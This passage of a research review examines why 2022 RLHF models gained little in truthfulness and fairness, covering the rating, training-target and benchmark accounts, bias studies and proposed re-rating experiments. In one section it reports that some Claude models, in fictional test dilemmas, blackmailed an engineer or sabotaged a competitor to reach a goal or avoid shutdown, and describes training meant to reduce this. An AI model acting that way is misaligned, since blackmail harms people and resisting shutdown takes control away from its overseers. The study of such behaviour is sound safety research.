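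*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result to *TruthRL*. It finds that moderate rewards for "I don't know" can significantly reduce wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. But a fixed reward sets one level of caution for every user, and someone asking about a drug dose may want a more cautious model than someone playing a quiz. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) therefore trains models to follow a confidence requirement that the user states in the prompt.

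### A new target or a better judge?

These successes do not show that the target was the only problem in 2022, because the studies changed both the target and how answers were judged. Tian and colleagues trained for factual accuracy and replaced human raters with software that checked every claim. Wen and colleagues also changed both when they rewarded true correctness. A defender of the rating account can therefore argue that truthfulness improved because the new checks caught errors that people miss.

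Wei and colleagues' results help separate the two explanations. Between RLHF and the two-level reward, the judge changed from a model of preferences to a check for correctness, yet the rate of false answers on CRAG fell only from 39.7% to 39.5%. Between the two-level and three-level rewards, the checker stayed the same and the rate halved. The better judge increased correct answers, but false answers fell substantially only when the reward also distinguished them from admissions of ignorance. This favors the training-target account, although the two-level reward did target correct answers, and its fault was that it targeted nothing else.

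The three-level reward still needs a judge who catches most errors. Suppose that a rater spots a false answer with probability d, and otherwise rewards it as if it were true. Answering then earns on average

p + (1 − p)(1 − 2d),

so the model should answer whenever p is above 1 − 1/(2d). A perfect judge gives the 50% threshold from before. In one of Wen and colleagues' settings, readers with the passage in front of them accepted 41% of wrong answers before any reinforcement learning. Their d of 0.59 lowers the threshold to 15%, so the model should guess even when it is probably wrong. If raters miss half of the false answers or more, guessing always pays. Real raters would probably encourage guessing even more than this, because people tend to mark down refusals.

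A better target would therefore have helped OpenAI most on closed-domain tasks, where raters could compare an answer with its source. Wu and colleagues' experiment supports this. Their workers had the relevant passages, and asking them directly about errors reduced errors further. The experiment doesn't show that the same raters could have trained a model to answer open questions truthfully.

Tian and colleagues' confidence-based method suggests that training for truthfulness does not always require checking answers against known facts. Its scores came from a Llama model's own answers, without any outside source. In biographies, 15.4% of Llama 2's claims were false after this training, compared with 29.9% after supervised fine-tuning. The model's answers already contained information about which claims were doubtful, and training could use it. The method was less reliable on medical questions,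 where it improved Llama 1's share of correct claims by only about one percentage point.

### Asking a model to avoid bias

The best-known early success in reducing bias came from giving models an instruction, without further training. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's RLHF models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters. On BBQ questions that leave out the facts needed to answer, models with fewer than 22 billion parameters showed almost no bias, but the larger ones often relied on stereotypes.

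Adding a request to avoid bias and stereotypes lowered the largest model's bias score by about 43%. When the model also wrote out how to avoid bias before answering, the score fell by about 84%. The models still answered accurately when the question contained the facts needed to answer it, so they were not just answering "unknown" every time.

The instruction did not define bias or explain how the researchers would measure it. Ganguli and colleagues conclude that large models had already learned what stereotyping is from their training text. This fits the training-target account, because the models had an ability they did not use by default. But it is weaker evidence than a training experiment, because it does not show that ordinary raters could have taught the models to use that ability by default.

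More RLHF lowered the bias score on BBQ even without the instruction, unlike with Sparrow. Bias was lowest for gender identity, race and sexual orientation, and the researchers speculate that crowdworkers had focused on those topics more often when trying to provoke harmful answers. If so, the harmlessness training was partly training against these biases, though nobody had planned it.

More RLHF had no clear effect on Winogender results. Ganguli and colleagues had the model fill in a pronoun, then measured the correlation between its probability of choosing a female one and the share of women in each occupation. Without an instruction, the correlation was about 0.6. It fell to nearly 0 in the largest model when the researchers asked it to avoid stereotypes and reason first, mostly because it switched to neutral pronouns. It rose close to 1 when they gave the model each occupation's actual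 percentages and asked it to match them. Opposite instructions moved this score in opposite directions, which they had not done to OpenAI's entropy score on the same sentences. The benchmark account's complaint about InstructGPT's Winogender result is therefore mainly about the scoring.

The models could also overcorrect. In a third test, a law professor asked whether to admit a student to a class, and the researchers changed only the student's race. With an instruction to ignore race, the largest model was 15 points less likely to recommend Black students than white students early in RLHF training. The gap closed after about 600 training steps, and by 1,000 steps the model was 10 points more likely to recommend Black students. Further training can therefore push a model past equal treatment unless the developer measures the gap and stops training when it closes.

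Later work disagrees about how general moral self-correction is. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) reports it in models below the 22-billion-parameter threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models are not morally sensitive and do not use outside feedback effectively when correcting themselves.

### Training for fairness

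Training a model to reduce a particular bias usually improves its results on tests for that bias. *FairReason* (2025) compared three ways of training language models and image-and-text models to be less biased, using BBQ and a similar test with images. Reinforcement learning worked best for every model family it tested.

Training a model against one kind of bias can make it less accurate on questions about others. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on BBQ's gender questions, then tested them on all nine kinds of bias. Average accuracy improved for most groups. But on questions that left out necessary facts, so that the right answer was "unknown", accuracy fell significantly in all three models when the question was about physical appearance. Accuracy also fell on such questions about sexual orientation and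 disability.

This is surprising, because the training favored "unknown" over naming a person about twice as often as the reverse. Half of the gender questions didn't give enough information to identify the right person, and each of these produced two comparisons that favored "unknown". The other half did give enough information, but only one of the two comparisons from each question favored the right person over "unknown". The models learned when to decline to answer gender questions, but did not apply this to questions about some other groups.

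Ordinary post-training can also affect groups unevenly. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compared pretrained models with instruction-tuned versions of the same architecture, across 29 models and 177 occupations. Post-training shifted the models' internal representation of disability toward lower odds of being hired, but shifted their representations of gender and race in the opposite direction. The paper attributes the difference partly to how unequally the training data represent marginalized groups. A developer who checked only race and gender would miss the effect on disabled applicants.

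Correcting a bias in proportions, such as a model nearly always writing about male mechanics, requires a training target that covers many answers at once. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models to match a chosen distribution. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the target was an even split between men and women. The original model scored 0.306 and the trained one 0.061, where 0 is a perfect match. Direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons between single answers, worsened the score to 0.500. If the score is the average distance from a 50% share, 0.500 means the model chose the same gender every time for any given prompt.

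That result fits the rating account, which holds that comparing single answers can't set a proportion for this kind of bias. It also supports the training-target account, because the bias shrank once developers trained for the proportion itself. The two accounts are hard to tell apart here, since a developer who trains for a proportion has to stop relying on ratings of single answers.

### Training on cases like the test

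When developers train a model for a property, they may improve only its score on the test that measures that property. Anthropic ran into this problem with a different kind of misbehavior. In fictional dilemmas, some of its Claude models blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged a competitor's work to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this.

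The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI system behaving well in dilemmas much like those in the test. This reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well, which the researchers attributed to the reward model being a poor measure of good behavior in such situations. Examples in which the AI system also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%.

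But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The researchers also trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, so Claude had no chance to misbehave itself. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the original test as it had with about 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and it did better in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

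Kutasov and colleagues studied harmful actions, not false claims or social bias, so their result applies to truthfulness and fairness only by analogy. The closest parallel for bias is Paraschou and colleagues' finding that training on one part of BBQ damaged performance on another. For truthfulness, Wei and colleagues' results are more reassuring. Training on CRAG lowered the rate of false answers on three other sets of questions, and also lowered it from 16.3% to 12.7% on a set of school mathematics problems. However, these questions all have short, checkable answers. Tian and colleagues tested their models on new people and diseases, but only in the same two kinds of text used in training.

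A sound benchmark can stop being a valid measure once developers train on similar cases. A large gain on BBQ after training on BBQ is weaker evidence of fairness than a smaller gain on a test that the training did not resemble. The 2022 benchmarks had many other faults, but this problem probably did not affect them, because OpenAI and Anthropic collected their ratings on customers' prompts and open conversations, not on questions written to resemble TruthfulQA or CrowS-Pairs.

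## Experiments that would tell the three accounts apart

Most of the studies that made models more truthful changed the training target and the judge together, so they don't show which of the two held back the models of 2022. The 2022 results don't show this either, because each benchmark score depends on many steps, and a fault in any of them lowers it.

### Why the 2022 scores fit all three accounts

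A simple model makes the problem concrete. Suppose that the gain a test shows is the product of four factors:

measured gain = s · d · w · t.

The first factor, s, is the share of comparisons in which the two answers differ in the property, for example because one is true and the other false. The second, d, is how much better than chance raters detect that difference. If raters who are asked which answer is truer pick correctly with probability c, then d = 2c − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The third, w, is how much a noticed difference counts when raters choose the better answer. The fourth, t, is the test's sensitivity, the share of a real change that shows up in the score. The model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured these factors for InstructGPT or Anthropic's assistant.

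With s = 0.10, d = 0.5, w = 0.4 and t = 0.5, the product is 0.01, which most tests could not distinguish from zero. Doubling any one of the four gives 0.02. Someone who sees only the score therefore can't tell whether it was kept low by the prompts, what the raters could detect, what they prioritized or the test.

Detection is part of the rating account, and sensitivity is part of the benchmark account. The other two factors are part of the training-target account because the developers chose the prompts and told raters what to prioritize.

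Because the factors are multiplied rather than added, no instruction or choice of prompts can help if d is zero. If raters consistently mistake convincing falsehoods for truths, d is negative, and telling them to care more about truth makes the language model less truthful. The formula leaves out how strongly reinforcement learning amplifies a preference. It also allows for an insensitive test but not for one that moves in the wrong direction, as OpenAI's entropy score could.

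### What each account predicts

To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to change one factor and hold the rest constant. The table lists each account's predictions, assuming that only that account is true.

| Change | Rating account | Training-target account | Benchmark account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions put truth and fairness first | Little gain, because raters still miss the same faults | Clear gain | Old scores stay flat |
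| Raters get more time, sources and tools | Clear gain | Little gain, because helpfulness still comes first | Old scores stay flat |
| More prompts put truth or fairness at stake | Little gain, because raters misjudge the new pairs too | Clear gain | Old scores stay flat |
| A better test measures the same models | Same small gain as before | Same small gain as before | Larger gain than the old test found |

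The last change is the cheapest, since it requires no training, and only that change can confirm the strong form of the benchmark account.

The rating account makes a sharper prediction about bias in proportions, such as the share of men among the mechanics in a model's stories. Giving raters more time and better tools should leave that share unchanged, but letting them score a whole set of stories together should shift it. If time and tools alone corrected the share, the rating account would be wrong about why it is skewed.

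### A factorial experiment

Changing one thing at a time can't show whether two accounts are both right. A factorial experiment, which tries every combination of several changes, can. Researchers would start from one pretrained model and train copies of it that differ in three respects:

- **Instructions.** Raters put helpfulness first, as OpenAI's did, or put truth and fairness first.
- **Information.** Raters work unaided within a few minutes (Wen and colleagues allowed three to ten), or they have sources, a search engine and as long as they need.
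- **Prompts.** The prompts follow OpenAI's customer mix, or half of them raise a question of fact or fairness.

The three two-way choices make eight combinations. Training each combination three times, with different random seeds, would produce 24 models, with 12 on each side of every choice. Everything else has to stay the same, including the number of comparisons and the amount of pretraining text mixed in, since mixing in that text alone shifted InstructGPT's scores for both bias and truthfulness.

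Researchers would then run the same tests on every model, including TruthfulQA and CrowS-Pairs as OpenAI scored them, a fact-check of answers to real requests, a comparison of answers to users with different names, and 100 stories from one prompt to measure proportions. A separate panel of raters should measure approval for all 24 models under one set of instructions. Otherwise a difference in approval could come from the raters rather than the models.

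The informative results are interactions, where the effect of one change depends on another. Suppose truth-first instructions double the weight from 0.4 to 0.8, and tools double detection from 0.5 to 1. The share stays at 0.10.

| Training | Real gain | Gain on a test with t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Truth-first instructions | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Time and tools | 0.04 | 0.02 |
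| Both | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Each change alone adds 0.02 to the real gain, but together they add 0.06, which is 0.02 more than they would if their effects were independent. The extra 0.02 would show that the rating and training-target accounts are both true, because the truth-first instructions add more once raters can see what they are supposed to reward. If only the rating account were true, the instructions would add nothing, with or without tools.

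If the effect of training depended on which test was used, that would point to the benchmark account. For example, if giving raters time and tools raised scores on the fact-check but barely changed scores on TruthfulQA, then raters had been missing falsehoods, and TruthfulQA did not register the improvement when they caught them. An interaction between instructions and prompts would be less useful, since both factors belong to the training-target account.

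The interaction in the table disappears on a logarithmic scale, where effects that multiply become additive, so researchers would need to choose the scale before they see the results. They would also need models with room to improve, because a model that already answers 95% of questions truthfully can't show a combined gain much larger than either separate gain.

### What is left of the 2022 models

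Only OpenAI and Anthropic could run new tests on the original models, if they have kept them. OpenAI withdrew GPT-3 and the InstructGPT models from its public service in January 2024, and Anthropic never released its 2022 assistant.

Open models can serve as stand-ins. Li and colleagues have already trained Pythia and Llama models on Anthropic's comparisons, but their largest had 7 billion parameters. A fair stand-in should have at least 13 billion, because Bai and colleagues saw smaller models get worse at standard tests after preference training. It should also be an old model, because a recent one may have been trained on the 2022 benchmarks and their answers.

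The comparisons are easier to obtain than the models. Anthropic published its helpfulness data, which include each conversation, both answers and the rater's choice. An experiment on these data would take much less compute than training 24 models.

### Re-rating Anthropic's comparisons

Fact-checkers would take a random sample of the pairs and mark which answer is truer, or that neither is, without seeing which one the rater chose. The proportion of pairs with a truer answer estimates s. Under the four-factor model, raters choose the truer answer in those pairs with probability (1 + d · w) / 2, which is 60% if d = 0.5 and w = 0.4, so the observed rate gives an estimate of d · w.

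A result of 60% would still fit more than one account, so three groups of new raters would judge the same pairs. The first group would get Anthropic's original instruction to pick the more helpful and honest answer, the second would be told to put truth first, and the third would say only which answer is truer. The third group's accuracy gives d, and dividing the product by d gives w.

| Correct when asked only which is truer | d | w | Truer answer wins, original instruction | Truer answer wins if nothing but truth counts |
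|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 75% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 60% | 100% |

The original preferences are the same in all three rows. In the top row, raters already care about truth as much as they can but rarely notice falsehoods, as the rating account holds. In the bottom row, they notice every falsehood but mostly disregard it, which favors the training-target account. The middle row combines the two problems. In practice, an instruction to put truth first would probably not raise w to 1. If it raised w from 0.4 to 0.8, the truer answer would win 70% of the time in the middle row.

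A new group of raters under the old instruction would give the truth-first group a fairer comparison than the choices already in the data. Those choices would be simpler to use, but Anthropic kept only pairs on which the rater had more than the weakest preference, and the rater had usually written the prompt.

If truer answers are also longer, clearer or more complete, raters would tend to choose them even without noticing any falsehoods. Researchers could control for this by adding pairs in which they have changed a single fact in an otherwise identical answer. Raters' choices on these pairs can depend only on that fact, although planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own.

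Unreliable raters could also distort a re-rating study. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. Raters may judge facts more consistently than harm, but a re-rating study should still show each rater some pairs twice and report its results with and without the raters who contradict themselves.

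### How many pairs the re-rating needs

To tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = ( 1.96 · √( 2p̄(1 − p̄) ) + 0.84 · √( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) )² / (p₁ − p₂)²

pairs, where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 5% level means that if the instruction has no effect, the study will wrongly find one 5% of the time. With 80% power, it will detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. For 60% and 70%, the formula gives (1.322 + 0.563)² / 0.01, or 356 pairs per group.

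Only pairs in which one answer is truer than the other count toward the 356. If 10% of pairs qualify, fact-checkers must check 3,560 pairs to find enough, although all groups can then judge the same ones. Checking a generated biography takes an estimated nine minutes. At that rate, checking both answers in every pair would take about 1,070 hours. Most chat answers contain fewer claims than a biography, so it would probably take less time.

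Smaller effects require larger samples, and telling 60% from 65% takes about 1,470 pairs per group. The formula also assumes independent judgments, but Anthropic's data are clustered. A conversation typically contains about four comparisons, and early in the project roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. Taking one pair per conversation would deal with the clustering within conversations. For the new groups, if each rater judges 10 pairs and the correlation between one rater's judgments is 0.05, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, from 356 to 516.

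The same method would be harder to apply to fairness. If 0.5% of pairs differ in fairness, finding 356 such pairs means reading about 71,000 comparisons, well over half of Anthropic's helpfulness data. The method would also miss skewed proportions entirely, because they cannot be seen in a single pair.

### Who has already looked at the preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) came close to the first step of the re-rating in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs on 23 features, including truthfulness, and used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred, with the other features held constant. Truthful answers were more likely to be preferred, and matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of preference.

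No single feature shifted the probability by more than about 6 points. On that estimate, a truer answer would beat an otherwise equal one at most 56% of the time, so d · w would be at most 0.12. Confirming that a 56% rate differs from 50% takes about 540 pairs, so a re-rating study should plan for more than 356 pairs.

This estimate could be too low. GPT-4 labeled the pairs without looking anything up, and random labeling errors would make truth seem to matter less than it did. The regression also controlled for whether an answer was logically sound and well supported, which are two of the signs raters use to recognize a true answer. Fact-checkers could correct the labels, and simply counting how often the truer answer won would avoid the second problem.

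Sharma and colleagues also tried something like the truth-first instruction on the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, instead of on raters. They began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. They then used the reward model to select the best of up to 4,096 answers to a user who had stated a misconception. With the added exchange, fewer of the selected answers endorsed the misconception, but the improvement was modest compared with that from an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, the ideal judge selected a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, and the ordinary reward model did so about 75% of the time.

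This result suggests that a better target helps somewhat and that most of the remaining gap is a failure to recognize the truth. It is weak evidence about people, since raters given an instruction may respond differently from a network already trained on other raters' choices.

### Separate scores for correctness and overall quality

In several datasets, people scored correctness separately from overall quality, which should help isolate the weight factor. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators scored 21,362 answers for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. Helpfulness and correctness correlated at 0.943, up from 0.853 in an earlier version of the dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that once nearly all answers are coherent, their helpfulness depends largely on their accuracy.

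If so, w is close to 1. But the same person gave both scores, so a good overall impression may have raised both. Hosking and colleagues, who gave the two tasks to separate groups, found a low weight for factual errors. The two studies also used different prompts and models, so using separate groups may not explain the whole contrast. The contrast is still a good reason to have different people answer the two questions in a re-rating.

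Annotators' agreement on correctness in *HelpSteer2* rose from 0.47 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect, after Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines and their contractor removed untrustworthy annotators. Better management may therefore improve error detection without new tools, although annotators can also agree on a mistake.

Asking raters how much they value truth does not reveal the weight either. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1,396 people who stated their priorities and then rated answers from 21 models. On average, they put the importance of factual, informative answers at 88.7 out of 100, second only to helpfulness. People who gave a quality higher priority favored models that other participants perceived as strong in it, but not answers that scored higher on text-based measures of it. Length, formatting and refusals were at least as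 closely related to their ratings as those measures were.

Nobody fact-checked these answers, so the study shows how ratings relate to perceived accuracy, not actual accuracy. It suggests that raters told to put truth first may try to do so and still reward whatever looks accurate to them. This would show up as low accuracy in the group that says only which answer is truer.

### What help does for raters

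The best measurements of detection come from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers who could search the web judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers to users were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker was right 87.7%.

An accuracy of 75% gives a d of about 0.5, which matches the value in the illustration partly by luck. If most of the sentences were accurate, a rater could beat 50% by approving everything, and the true d would be lower.

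Jain and colleagues then took the sentences the AI was least confident about and gave nine groups of raters different kinds of help, while a tenth group worked alone. Only showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3% compared with 69.3% for the group without help. Raters given this evidence did better than the unaided group when the AI's verdict was correct and no worse when it was wrong.

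Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% accuracy when the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes cases where the AI misled raters, including one in which all three unaided raters chose correctly and all three assisted raters followed the AI to the wrong answer. These cases were selected as examples, so they don't show how often the AI misleads raters.

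With practice, unaided raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations stopped helping. Raters who saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence were now less accurate than those working alone. The information condition in a factorial experiment should therefore give raters evidence but no verdicts, and all groups should have equal practice. Jain and colleagues measured only the ratings and trained no model on them, so their results bear on d but don't show how much of a gain in d reaches the model.

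### Training runs that fill part of the design

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how giving the customer better information affects a simulated shopping assistant trained on the customer's preferences. A larger language model played the customer, who could not see the products' features. One version of the assistant learned from preferences the customer gave right after the conversation, and the other from preferences given after the customer found out whether the purchase met the stated need. Both versions had the same instructions and products.

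Two hundred people then tried the two versions.

| | Feedback before the outcome | Feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once they knew the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit from the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

Immediate approval was nearly the same for both assistants, although one served its users far better. Better-informed feedback improved the model without a change in the target, as the rating account predicts. The improvement extended to tests unrelated to shopping. On one set of hallucination tests, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on informed feedback.

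But Liang and colleagues designed a task in which the decisive fact is always hidden, so d was bound to be low. They did not vary the instructions, so they can't show what asking for truth alone would have achieved.

Wu and colleagues ran nearly the reverse experiment. Their raters were all well informed, and the experiment mainly varied whether they marked errors or compared answers overall. This roughly covers the two instruction conditions for well-informed raters in the factorial design. People only slightly preferred the model trained on marked errors, which was more factual, to the one trained on overall comparisons, rating its answers better in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%.

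The two studies suggest that information and instructions can each make a difference. The studies can't show whether one changes the effect of the other, because they used different tasks, models and raters. Testing this would take a single experiment that also gave truth-first instructions to poorly informed raters.

The prompt mix has had the least direct testing. Anthropic trained on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, but the question to the raters changed along with the prompts, so those results don't isolate the effect of the prompts. Researchers could test this factor by retraining the models twice, once without the comparisons that Li and colleagues estimated did the most damage to truthfulness, and once without an equal number chosen at random.
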